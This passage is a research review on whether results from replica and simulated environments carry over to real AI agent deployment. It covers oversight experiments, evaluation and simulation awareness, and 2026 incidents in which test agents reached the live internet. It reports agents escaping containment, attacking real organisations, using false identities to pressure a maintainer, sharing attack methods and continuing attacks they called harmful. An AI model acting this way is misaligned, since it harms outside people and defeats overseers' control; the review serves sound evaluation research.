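It isn't clear how people would behave if the money and the account were their own. They might read an approval screen more carefully with £24 of their own at stake. But someone who has approved 200 purchases without a problem probably reads the next one less carefully, and that habit takes months to form. In an hour-long session where a quarter of the runs contain a planted mistake, people have good reason to stay alert.

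Observing supervisors while agents make mistakes at a realistic rate would take a lot of time. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, an experimenter needs about 100,000 supervised runs to see 100 mistakes. *BrowserArena*'s new participants took 57 seconds on average to compare a pair of runs. If supervising one run took as long, the supervision alone would take nearly 1,600 hours.

Real stakes are easier to arrange. An experimenter could give each participant £40, let an agent spend it on a kettle, and let the participant keep the change, minus a deduction if the kettle is wrong. This works on a replica as well as on a live shop, so it could separate the effect of having money at stake from the effect of using a real site. It would not reproduce the fear of losing an account or of sending an embarrassing message to an employer.

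### From sandboxed success to real accounts

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a formal way to decide how far evidence from a controlled setting supports a claim about real use. They define 15 dimensions of evidence, such as observability, reproducibility and containment, and grade each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong in relation to a particular claim. The grade for the whole claim is then the lowest grade among the dimensions that it needs:

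𝓛(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every dimension *d* in Rel(*D*),

where *D* is the claim, Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions whose failure would invalidate it, and *e*(*d*) is the grade of the evidence on dimension *d*.

One of their worked examples is the claim that an agent with high success on WebArena and a similar environment, ToolSandbox, will operate safely on real accounts. If the runs are fully recorded and the version of the tasks is fixed, observability and reproducibility are strong. If the tests leave out hidden instructions and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and real consequences is weak. Evidence that permission controls would contain an agent with authority over a real account is absent. The lowest grade sets the result, so the evidence for the whole claim is also graded absent.

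More runs on the same replica would not change this. The experimenter could instead test the permission controls, or claim only that the agent completes tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

The rule is useful for finding the next thing to measure, but it is deliberately crude. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades by judgement and ran no new experiments. They note that a grade is not a probability of safety, and that even strong grades on every dimension would not prove the claim. The rule also gives the same result to a claim missing one piece of evidence and a claim with no evidence at all. The result also depends heavily on which dimensions someone considers necessary. They must justify that choice, but the framework can't determine whether it is right.

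If a safeguard enforces a limit whatever the agent does, the safety claim can rest on evidence about the safeguard, and it may no longer matter how faithfully the replica tested the agent. This holds only if the safeguard doesn't depend on the same information as the agent. If an agent is buying a kettle with a prepaid card that has £30 on it, the card limits the loss to £30 on any site, however misleading the page. A monitor that reads the same page as the agent, or relies on the agent's summary of it, can be misled by the same content.

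Singh and colleagues also list human supervision among the gaps in current evidence. Supervisors can hide an agent's failures by quietly repairing them, and they add unmodelled delays. Singh and colleagues therefore want experimenters to record when each alert appeared and which interventions came late or not at all, and to count what the agent achieved alone separately from what it achieved with help.

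### A paired experiment on oversight

None of these studies applies the same overseer to matched runs in both settings. *AgentRewardBench* used the same judges and the same four models but different tasks, and *WebHarbor* scored its live benchmarks with different judges from the one it used on its replicas. A direct test of effect transfer would need four groups of runs: replica and live, each with and without oversight. If *R* and *L* are the shares of replica and live runs that end well, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without oversight, then

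difference in effect = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) − (*R*₁ − *R*₀).

A result near zero would mean that the benefit transfers in percentage points. The experimenter should also report the share of failures prevented.

Planting the mistakes gives the live runs a known outcome. An experiment could use a shop that exists both as a replica and as a live site whose owner permits the test, with the same agent, harness and task in both and all runs in the same week. In a random half of the runs, the harness replaces one of the agent's choices with a predetermined wrong one, for example by putting a 1.2-litre kettle in the basket when the user asked for a 1.5-litre one. Anyone can tell that this is wrong without access to the live catalogue. If the agent corrects the mistake itself, the experimenter records that and doesn't count it as the supervisor's success.

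In both settings, the software blocks the final request, as in ClawBench, and the supervisor approves or rejects it. A person checks the runs without planted mistakes, because some will contain natural mistakes and the rest are used to calculate the false-alarm rate. Planted mistakes should be rare in some of the supervised runs, to test whether the supervisor's attention fades. The experiment also needs a weak agent and a strong one, because the *WebHarbor* judge's misses depended so much on the agent.

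A cheaper version would record the runs first and show them to judges and monitors afterwards. This measures detection and false alarms, but not whether an intervention helps. On a live shop, the supervisor may notice that the agent has picked the wrong kettle but find that the basket has expired, or the agent may fail to get back to the right product. The experiment would reveal these problems only if the supervisor could step in during the run.

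The full version takes many runs because the result is a difference between two differences. With *n* runs in each of the four groups and a success rate *p* of about 60%, the standard error is

√(4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

or 6.9 points with 200 runs per group. An experiment of 800 runs could therefore miss a 10-point difference in effect quite easily. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,500 runs per group, or 6,000 in all, which would cost roughly $15,000 at the $2.50 per run that Jang and colleagues reported for Odysseys, before paying any supervisors. Matching the runs task by task should reduce the number.

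Even with this design, agents may recognise a replica and behave differently there. The supervisors in the two settings would then be watching different behaviour, a problem that more runs would not fix.

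## Whether agents notice that a setting is simulated

An agent that notices something artificial about a replica may develop evaluation awareness, simulation awareness or both. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simulation awareness is its belief that the services or tool results it encounters are not real, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the two can bias a test in opposite directions. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, so the test underestimates misbehaviour. If it thinks no real people are affected, it may do things it would otherwise avoid, and the test then overestimates misbehaviour.

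Suppose a user sets a spending limit of £25 and the only suitable kettle costs £26. An agent that suspects its obedience is being tested may stop and ask, while an agent that thinks the shop is fake may buy the kettle because no real money will be spent.

The direction of the error also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Suspecting a test of capability can make a model behave worse. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a simulated re-creation of a security incident, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in a constructed capability test and then tried creative workarounds that broke the limits of its task.

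### How easily models recognise a test

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, July 2026) compared GPT-5.2's runs on traditional tests with its ordinary conversations with ChatGPT users. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and decided whether it came from an evaluation. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how its work would be checked.

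| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about how it is overseen | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on production conversations mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

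The first row measures what a model can recognise when asked to look, and the last measures what it mentions unprompted while working. The true rate of awareness probably lies in the wide range between them.

The tests did not include browsing, but tasks on replicas often have a similar format. For example, the WebHarbor task described earlier ends by asking for the code on a share page. A real customer would rarely want the code read back, but the experimenter can check it. Tasks with easily verified outcomes may therefore be easier to recognise as tests.

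### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues propose replacing invented test prompts with real ones. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Model graders then count each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders measure the rate in production.

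The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. On all three measures of awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production, far closer than the traditional tests were.

The forecasts were less clearly successful. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Like the correlation between replica and live scores, this one would be the same even if there were a constant error, such as every forecast being three times too high.

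Replay can also be compared with a tougher baseline, which assumes that each behaviour's rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this baseline for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, and on only three of the other nine. Replay therefore seems most useful when rates change a lot from one model to the next, which is also when an experimenter most needs a forecast.

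The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find out where such errors come from, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If *r*(old) is the new model's rate on the previous model's conversations, *r*(own) its rate on its own conversations, and *r*(use) its rate in production, then

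*r*(old) ÷ *r*(use) = [*r*(old) ÷ *r*(own)] × [*r*(own) ÷ *r*(use)].

The first factor on the right is the error from using an earlier model's conversations. The second is the error from the artificial environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same on both sides. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its error the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch in how they generated responses, which they have since corrected.

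The same check would work for a replica. Before testing a new agent, an experimenter could run an agent that people already use on both the replica and the live site, and measure the replica's error by comparing the results. The experimenter could not automatically correct the new agent's result by the same amount, because a different agent may react to different flaws.

### Tools that return invented results

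A conversation is fairly easy to replay because its opening contains most of what the model needs. An agent also depends on files, websites and other services that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore use a second model as a tool simulator, which writes the result each tool call would have returned.

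They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The record of the original run, so that an identical request can receive an identical answer and a failed connection can fail again.
- The code files as they stood at the time, in a sealed container where the simulator can run commands and return the real output.
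- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results from other runs.
- Read-only access to network services, which lets the simulator look things up without changing them.

A GPT-5.4 detector then received a real and a simulated continuation of the same run, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would be wrong in 50% of pairs.

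The result is impressive, but it shows parity only against that detector. Williams and colleagues alternately improved the simulator and the detector's instructions over eight rounds. This makes the test harder to pass, but a stronger model might still find differences. The researchers also note that the original record helps less when the new agent takes a very different path. Replayed web traffic has a similar problem, since there is no recorded reply to an agent's unexpected actions.

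The aids would also work less well for a shopping agent than for a coding agent. An experimenter can save an exact copy of a code repository but not of a commercial shop. With read-only access, the simulator could fetch a real product page, but it would have to invent everything that depends on the agent's changes, such as a basket total after a discount. A replica's server calculates that total correctly, but its catalogue may be far too small.

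### Ordinary tasks in a simulated environment

A model may suspect that it is being tested because its environment looks wrong or because the task is unusual. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes.

The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the tool results for the model under test. To make the simulation more realistic, they copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised tasks from AISI staff's real Claude Code sessions and had models do the same tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks matched, a model could not use the subject of the work to tell real sessions from simulated ones.

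When shown one simulated run and one real run, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated one. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved version of Petri less test-like than the original in 74% of comparisons.

Even with realistic tools, the models could recognise the scenarios written to tempt them into sabotaging safety research, and they often pointed out that the situations were sensitive and high-stakes. In these scenarios, with reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%.

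Souly and colleagues argue that a task that arouses suspicion damages a test less if it would arouse the same suspicion in real use. This is reasonable for situations that are rare but do occur. On a replica shop, it would apply to an unusually large purchase, but probably not to a request no customer would make, such as one for a share code.

Petri can also make awareness look rarer than it is. When the model being tested says it is in an evaluation, the model running the test can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Counting only the final version of the conversation would leave out the suspicion that caused the restart, so Souly and colleagues report results separately for the final version and for all versions.

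### Real harnesses and repeated criticism

Newer models have been harder to convince that a simulated setting is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tested two ways to make Petri more realistic. The study had contributors from AISI and Anthropic.

In the first method, critique refinement, the simulator drafts its next action and a copy of the model under test suggests how to make it look more like real use. The simulator revises the draft, and the copy picks the more convincing version. The main experiment ran this process twice for each of four competing drafts on every turn. The second method, DISH, runs the model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its messages so that the simulator still controls what the model sees.

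The measure was the share of pairs in which the model under test ranked the simulated run as more realistic than a real one. The two methods used different sets of scenarios, so each has its own baseline.

| Model | Ordinary Petri | Critique refinement | Ordinary Petri, coding scenarios | DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
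| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the methods beat either one alone on the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still ranked the simulated run as more realistic in only 9% of pairs. DISH alone did not reduce how often models mentioned testing.

Many of these scenarios involved temptations that are rare in ordinary work, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran a test with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Even then, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the simulated run for the real one less than 20% of the time when either method was used alone, well below the near-parity in AISI's April study. Models may have become better at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different real sessions and harnesses.

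As critique refinement made the scenarios more believable, they drifted from their original purpose. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This is less of a problem with a replica, because its builder can change a page's appearance or data without rewriting the task.

### When models call their tool results fabricated

In a November report, Järviniemi and colleagues measured simulation awareness in eight models. They wrote 100 cybersecurity scenarios to investigate behaviour like that of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which attacked real people during an AISI test in July. A Petri simulator generated a fake result for every tool call, and the researchers read the models' full reasoning.

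In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other six models in fewer than 10%. These figures count only runs in which a model asserted this, and models raised the possibility more often. Astra's statements were correct, but they make its behaviour hard to interpret.

A high rate over a long run doesn't require the simulation to be obviously bad. In runs that used the whole budget, Astra typically took about 146 turns. If each turn independently had a 1.5% chance of convincing it that the results were fake, the chance over the whole run would be

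1 − 0.985¹⁴⁶ ≈ 89%.

A simulator with the same flaws would convince the agent that the setting is real in only 14% of ten-turn runs. A simulator that passes a short test could therefore fail in a long one.

For their September report on the same scenarios, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such errors. They gave the simulator tools for exact calculations, such as computing file fingerprints, and had it rewrite a result when Astra noticed a mistake. Astra still found some genuine errors, but it also claimed errors that did not exist. In one run, it called a fingerprint synthetic for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint did have 64.

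Astra sometimes justified attacking its targets by claiming that they were not real. Overall, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may explain part of the difference but say they cannot tell how much.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports the opposite ranking from AISI's. Across more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on internal Codex work, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these tasks were not the desperate cybersecurity challenges that AISI chose, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on the simulation, but given these differences, it doesn't prove that awareness caused either result.

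### Cues on replica websites

A replica doesn't need a model to invent its pages, so it should avoid many of the contradictions that arise when a model simulates tool results. It has other signs of being artificial, which may include a local address that no public site would use, brands that don't exist, a date that never changes, and a tiny catalogue.

Some of these cues have a scientific purpose. In WebPageBench, Emelyanov and colleagues gave pages neutral addresses so that agents could not rely on training data about the platforms the pages imitate. They also replaced the names of 75 authors and 229 book titles with invented Russian ones. These changes make the test fairer, but two of the addresses, "bench_catalog_main" and "bench_hotel_search", are obvious cues for a model trained on text about benchmarks.

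An experimenter can fix some cues easily. The test browser can display a realistic address while sending its requests to the replica, and a script can move the dates forward. Adding a million believable products with uneven reviews is much harder. Visual defects that builders miss are another possible cue, though models may not attend much to appearance. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, the camera images looked artificial, but models rarely mentioned it.

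Real sites also have some of the features that models take as signs of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the person attacked in the July incident was real, and catalogued the bad reasons the models gave for saying no. In 43% of responses, one reason was that the person's software had few downloads, and in 12%, one was that the date was 2026, which was correct. The researchers also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of real internal traffic. Agents would therefore sometimes doubt even a replica with no artificial cues, or the real site of a small shop.

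No one seems to have varied these cues one at a time on replica websites and measured what agents did. The nearest work is *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?* (Habdank, 2026), which puts agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. Early agents noticed that equipment readings started at zero, that timestamps counted from the start of the simulation, that two readings could have the same time, and that the crew had placeholder names. Habdank corrected each cue but did not measure their effects separately.

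After the corrections, words such as "simulation" appeared in the written reports of only three of 672 episodes. They were much more common in the models' reasoning. Before any attack began, Grok 4.7 used such words in 75% of episodes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6 under the same instructions. Someone who read only the reports would have thought the corrections had worked almost completely.

GPT-6 Astra used these words in only one of 33 episodes, although it called its tools fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs. A program calculated the habitat's readings consistently, while a model made up AISI's tool results. That could explain the difference, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Habdank counted words over a short opening period and AISI classified whole runs.

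A direct experiment on a replica shop could vary four cues at once: the address, the brand, the date and the size of the catalogue. With two versions of each, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations. Fifty runs of each make 800 in all, and every cue then has 400 runs with it and 400 without. If agents break a spending limit in about 30% of runs, the standard error for a cue's average effect is

√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

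The design would probably detect a 10-point effect but could easily miss a 4-point one. Researchers would also need to choose the size of the shop's catalogue carefully, because a larger catalogue makes the task harder as well as more believable.

### Whether suspicion changes what agents do

Most studies count what models write about being tested, and even these counts are unreliable. *Propensity Inference* (2026) scans records for unprompted awareness, but a manual check found that all the flags for models other than Claude were false or ambiguous. Scanners can also miss real cases. In AISI's September tests, tools that read a whole record at once sometimes missed Astra's statements, so the researchers began checking each message separately.

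Even when an agent's statement of suspicion is correctly identified, it doesn't prove that suspicion changed the outcome. In SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when they were suspicious. If suspicion caused DeepSeek's whole gap and occurred in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36%, compared with 39% without any suspicion.

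But the type of task could produce a similar gap by itself. Suppose half the tasks have an obvious danger, and in these the model becomes suspicious in 30% of runs and acts unsafely in 20%. In the other half, the danger is subtle, and the figures are 5% and 45%. Even if suspicion has no effect on any individual run, the model will act unsafely in about 24% of the suspicious runs and 34% of the rest, because a larger share of the suspicious runs involve obvious dangers, which the model handles better.

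In individual records, agents that saw signs of a test have both complied and refused. In one SayDo episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, decided that it was probably meant to pour the liquid, and poured it. In an early lunar habitat run, an agent found files that labelled the attack as test material and refused to follow it.

Habdank's later runs offer a better comparison. When the instructions presented the attacker's messages as the agent's own assignment, Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six runs, and in five of them it had mentioned a simulation beforehand. When the instructions presented the same messages as coming from a peer, it again mentioned a simulation in five of six runs but never shut anything down. Mentioning a simulation therefore did not determine the outcome, though it might still have had a smaller effect.

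Varying a test's realism is more informative than waiting for models to comment on it, but doing so can also change other things that affect behaviour. After critique refinement, ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three of Ahlqvist and colleagues' four models and fell for GPT-5.5. They traced the fall to the new scenarios, which no longer provoked drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. They also cite work on Gram, an auditing system for Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage almost to zero. More realism can raise or lower the measured rate, and neither result by itself shows whether the model believed the setting was real.

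Less misbehaviour in a later model is equally ambiguous. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that a future model that shows far fewer problems might have learned to avoid detection.

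Simulation awareness also complicates experiments on monitors. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the excuse that nobody real is affected. The excuse is true on a replica, so an experimenter can't easily say whether accepting it was a mistake, even though accepting it on a live site could let real harm through. The experimenter therefore has to tell the monitor beforehand to judge every action as if the site were real, and count each acceptance of the excuse as a missed warning.

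## Incidents on real systems and their re-creation in simulation

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents reached the live internet and acted against real people and companies unconnected to the tests, often while calling these targets simulated. These incidents are case reports, so they don't measure how common the behaviour is. Researchers have since re-created several of them in simulation, providing a rare opportunity to observe the same behaviour in both settings.

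### How the agents reached real systems

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one such exercise by seven models in July. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

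Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Resetting a replica would have removed these, but AISI could not reset the live web.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests with a different fault. The prompts told agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. In six runs, agents broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these runs by searching 141,006 records. That search missed some relevant records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar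 severity.

The agents at OpenAI had no direct internet access but broke out. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, which draws on a presentation about the incident, agents given impossible tasks found an internal server that could reach the internet. They left one another notes there, including working attack methods, and eventually used these to look for their test's answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reprints Hugging Face's notice, which reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI had also missed warning signs, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

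| Test | Route to the internet | What the agents appeared to believe |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Access allowed | The maintainer was simulated |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Access left open by mistake | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Access left open by mistake | The internet was simulated |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Access left open by mistake | The internet was simulated, until it recognised a real company |
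| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | Access left open by mistake | The machines belonged to the exercise |
| OpenAI, several agents | Break-out through an internal server | They were taking a well-known public test |

The last column relies mainly on what the agents wrote, which is weak evidence of what they believed. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

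### Resuming the runs with edited evidence

In those experiments, Anthropic restarted each run from a chosen point after changing what the model had seen. It also showed each tool result from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment after only 1% of its actions.

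Anthropic then added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing a malicious software package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. It stopped using that route only when told unambiguously that the server was live and not a copy, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

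Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system in about 69% of resumed runs, and adding proof that the business was real barely changed that rate. A notice forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and an instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. In the original live run, the internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic presented this in July as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was probably unusually good.

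Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar with AISI's most serious run. During long runs, the software periodically replaces the full record with a summary. They edited this summary just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, adding up to 16 clarifications, including one that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue while a simulator without internet access produced every tool result.

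Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. When a further section prohibiting the attack was added, it still continued in three of 25 runs. Yet once it had about four clarifications, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they also said the attack would harm a real person. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

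This is a problem for a simple form of oversight, in which a supervisor interrupts an agent to ask whether its target is real. The agent may answer correctly, then continue the attack after the supervisor approves the next step based on that answer.

Warnings also wore off quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An experiment that measured only the next action would therefore overstate how well such a warning works.

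All these resumed runs began with an attack already planned or under way. A model may be more likely to continue misbehaviour already in its record than to begin it, so the results are much better evidence about what stops an attack than about how often models start one.

### A hundred scenarios and eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues used their 100 simulated scenarios to study how attacks start. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Each model attempted every scenario two to five times. The most serious stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

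Anthropic built its own simulated exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as using a false identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
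| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested |

(The rates for Astra and Sol are slightly higher than those in AISI's September report on the same scenarios.)

Mythos 5 did much the worst in both tests, but the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed greatly between them, partly because of which behaviours each test counted. In AISI's scenarios, for example, Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Anthropic's simulator also tried to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Rates from either test are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scenario and the definition of harm.

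AISI's live test included two of the same models, which allows a rough comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of live runs and reached the most serious stage in 60% of simulated ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3% and 7%. The models rank in the same order in both settings, but the simulated rates are more than twice as high, even though the live figures count any unsanctioned action. This difference is weak evidence about realism, because the researchers wrote the scenarios after the incident to look for this behaviour and started every run with a history of failure.

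The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 come from 300 and 500 runs, respectively. If the runs were independent, the true rates on these scenarios are very probably below 1% and 0.6%. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might not hold back.

For Opus 5.5, Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether lower attack rates come from better alignment or from better recognition of tests, because the newer Anthropic models show evaluation awareness. (Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs.) More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't settle this, since a model that recognises the test would presumably keep behaving well in it.

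### Reproducing the Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* divides that incident into four steps: writing to a shared server, asking other agents for help, sharing an attack method, and using one to reach an outside system. The researchers built a small environment for each step with mock versions of the services and ran each model 64 times per step. They tested one agent at a time, and a program wrote the other agents' notes.

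In all 64 runs of the first step, GLM 5.2 tried to get the server to fetch forbidden files. Its output included reservations about hacking in only two runs but concerns about making up data in 47, so a general impression that the model was scrupulous would have been misleading. It rarely asked other agents for help, but did so much more often when the researchers added one line telling it that it had been trained to collaborate. The researchers don't know what notes the real agents had seen, and think this is where their reproduction is most likely to be inaccurate.

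In the last step, out-of-scope hacking was very common. Anthropic built a simplified version of the same attack and found that none of its eight production models carried it out, though a variant of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did in 38% of runs. Both tests are reasonable simplifications of the same event, but their results were nearly opposite. They mostly used different models and gave different instructions. Anthropic told its agents that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, while the other environment contained a file giving the location of the reference solutions.

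Neither re-creation reproduces the number of agents. The original incident built up over many thousands of runs that shared a server. If an agent posts a working attack in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6% in 64 runs, and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99% in 5,000.

After the first post, the other runs are no longer independent, since any agent can copy the method. Testing the agents separately could show that each is fairly safe without showing what the group would do.

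The researchers also say they succeeded only because they knew what to look for. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that its own pre-release testing had never combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution. The re-creations are good evidence that simulations can reproduce these behaviours, but they don't show that anyone would have thought to run the right simulation in June.

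### Whether to discount misbehaviour in a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that if an agent in a simulated test writes that its target is fake and then attacks it, evaluators should still treat this as important evidence of misalignment. In the incidents, models also said that real people were fake, often for bad reasons, and OpenAI has seen occasional simulation awareness in real internal use. A model's statement that its situation is fake is therefore poor evidence that it would behave well in a real one.

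Harmful actions in a simulation may deserve less weight because the agent is right that the situation is fake. Anthropic found that its models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. If the simulator's messages read as though a language model wrote them, the agent has good reason to doubt that they are real, and its behaviour is less worrying. Taking such runs at face value would also penalise a model for recognising a simulation.

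The disagreement is partly about which quantity someone wants to know. Let *a* be the share of runs on real systems in which an agent wrongly decides that the setting is fake, *h*₁ its rate of harmful action in those runs, and *h*₀ its rate in the others. Then

harm rate on real systems = *a* × *h*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *h*₀.

A simulation can help to estimate *h*₁, the chance that an agent causes harm when it believes the setting is fake, but it is of little use for estimating *a*, the chance that the agent wrongly believes this in a real setting. Suppose an agent has an *h*₁ of 60% and a 1% chance of causing harm when it believes the setting is real (*h*₀). If it mistakes 30% of real runs for fake ones, it causes harm in about 19% of real runs. If it mistakes only 0.76% of them, the rate that OpenAI reported for simulation awareness in its internal traffic, it causes harm in about 1.4%. On this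 view, evaluators should discount the harm rate they measured in simulation but still accept the finding that the agent attacks what it thinks is fake.

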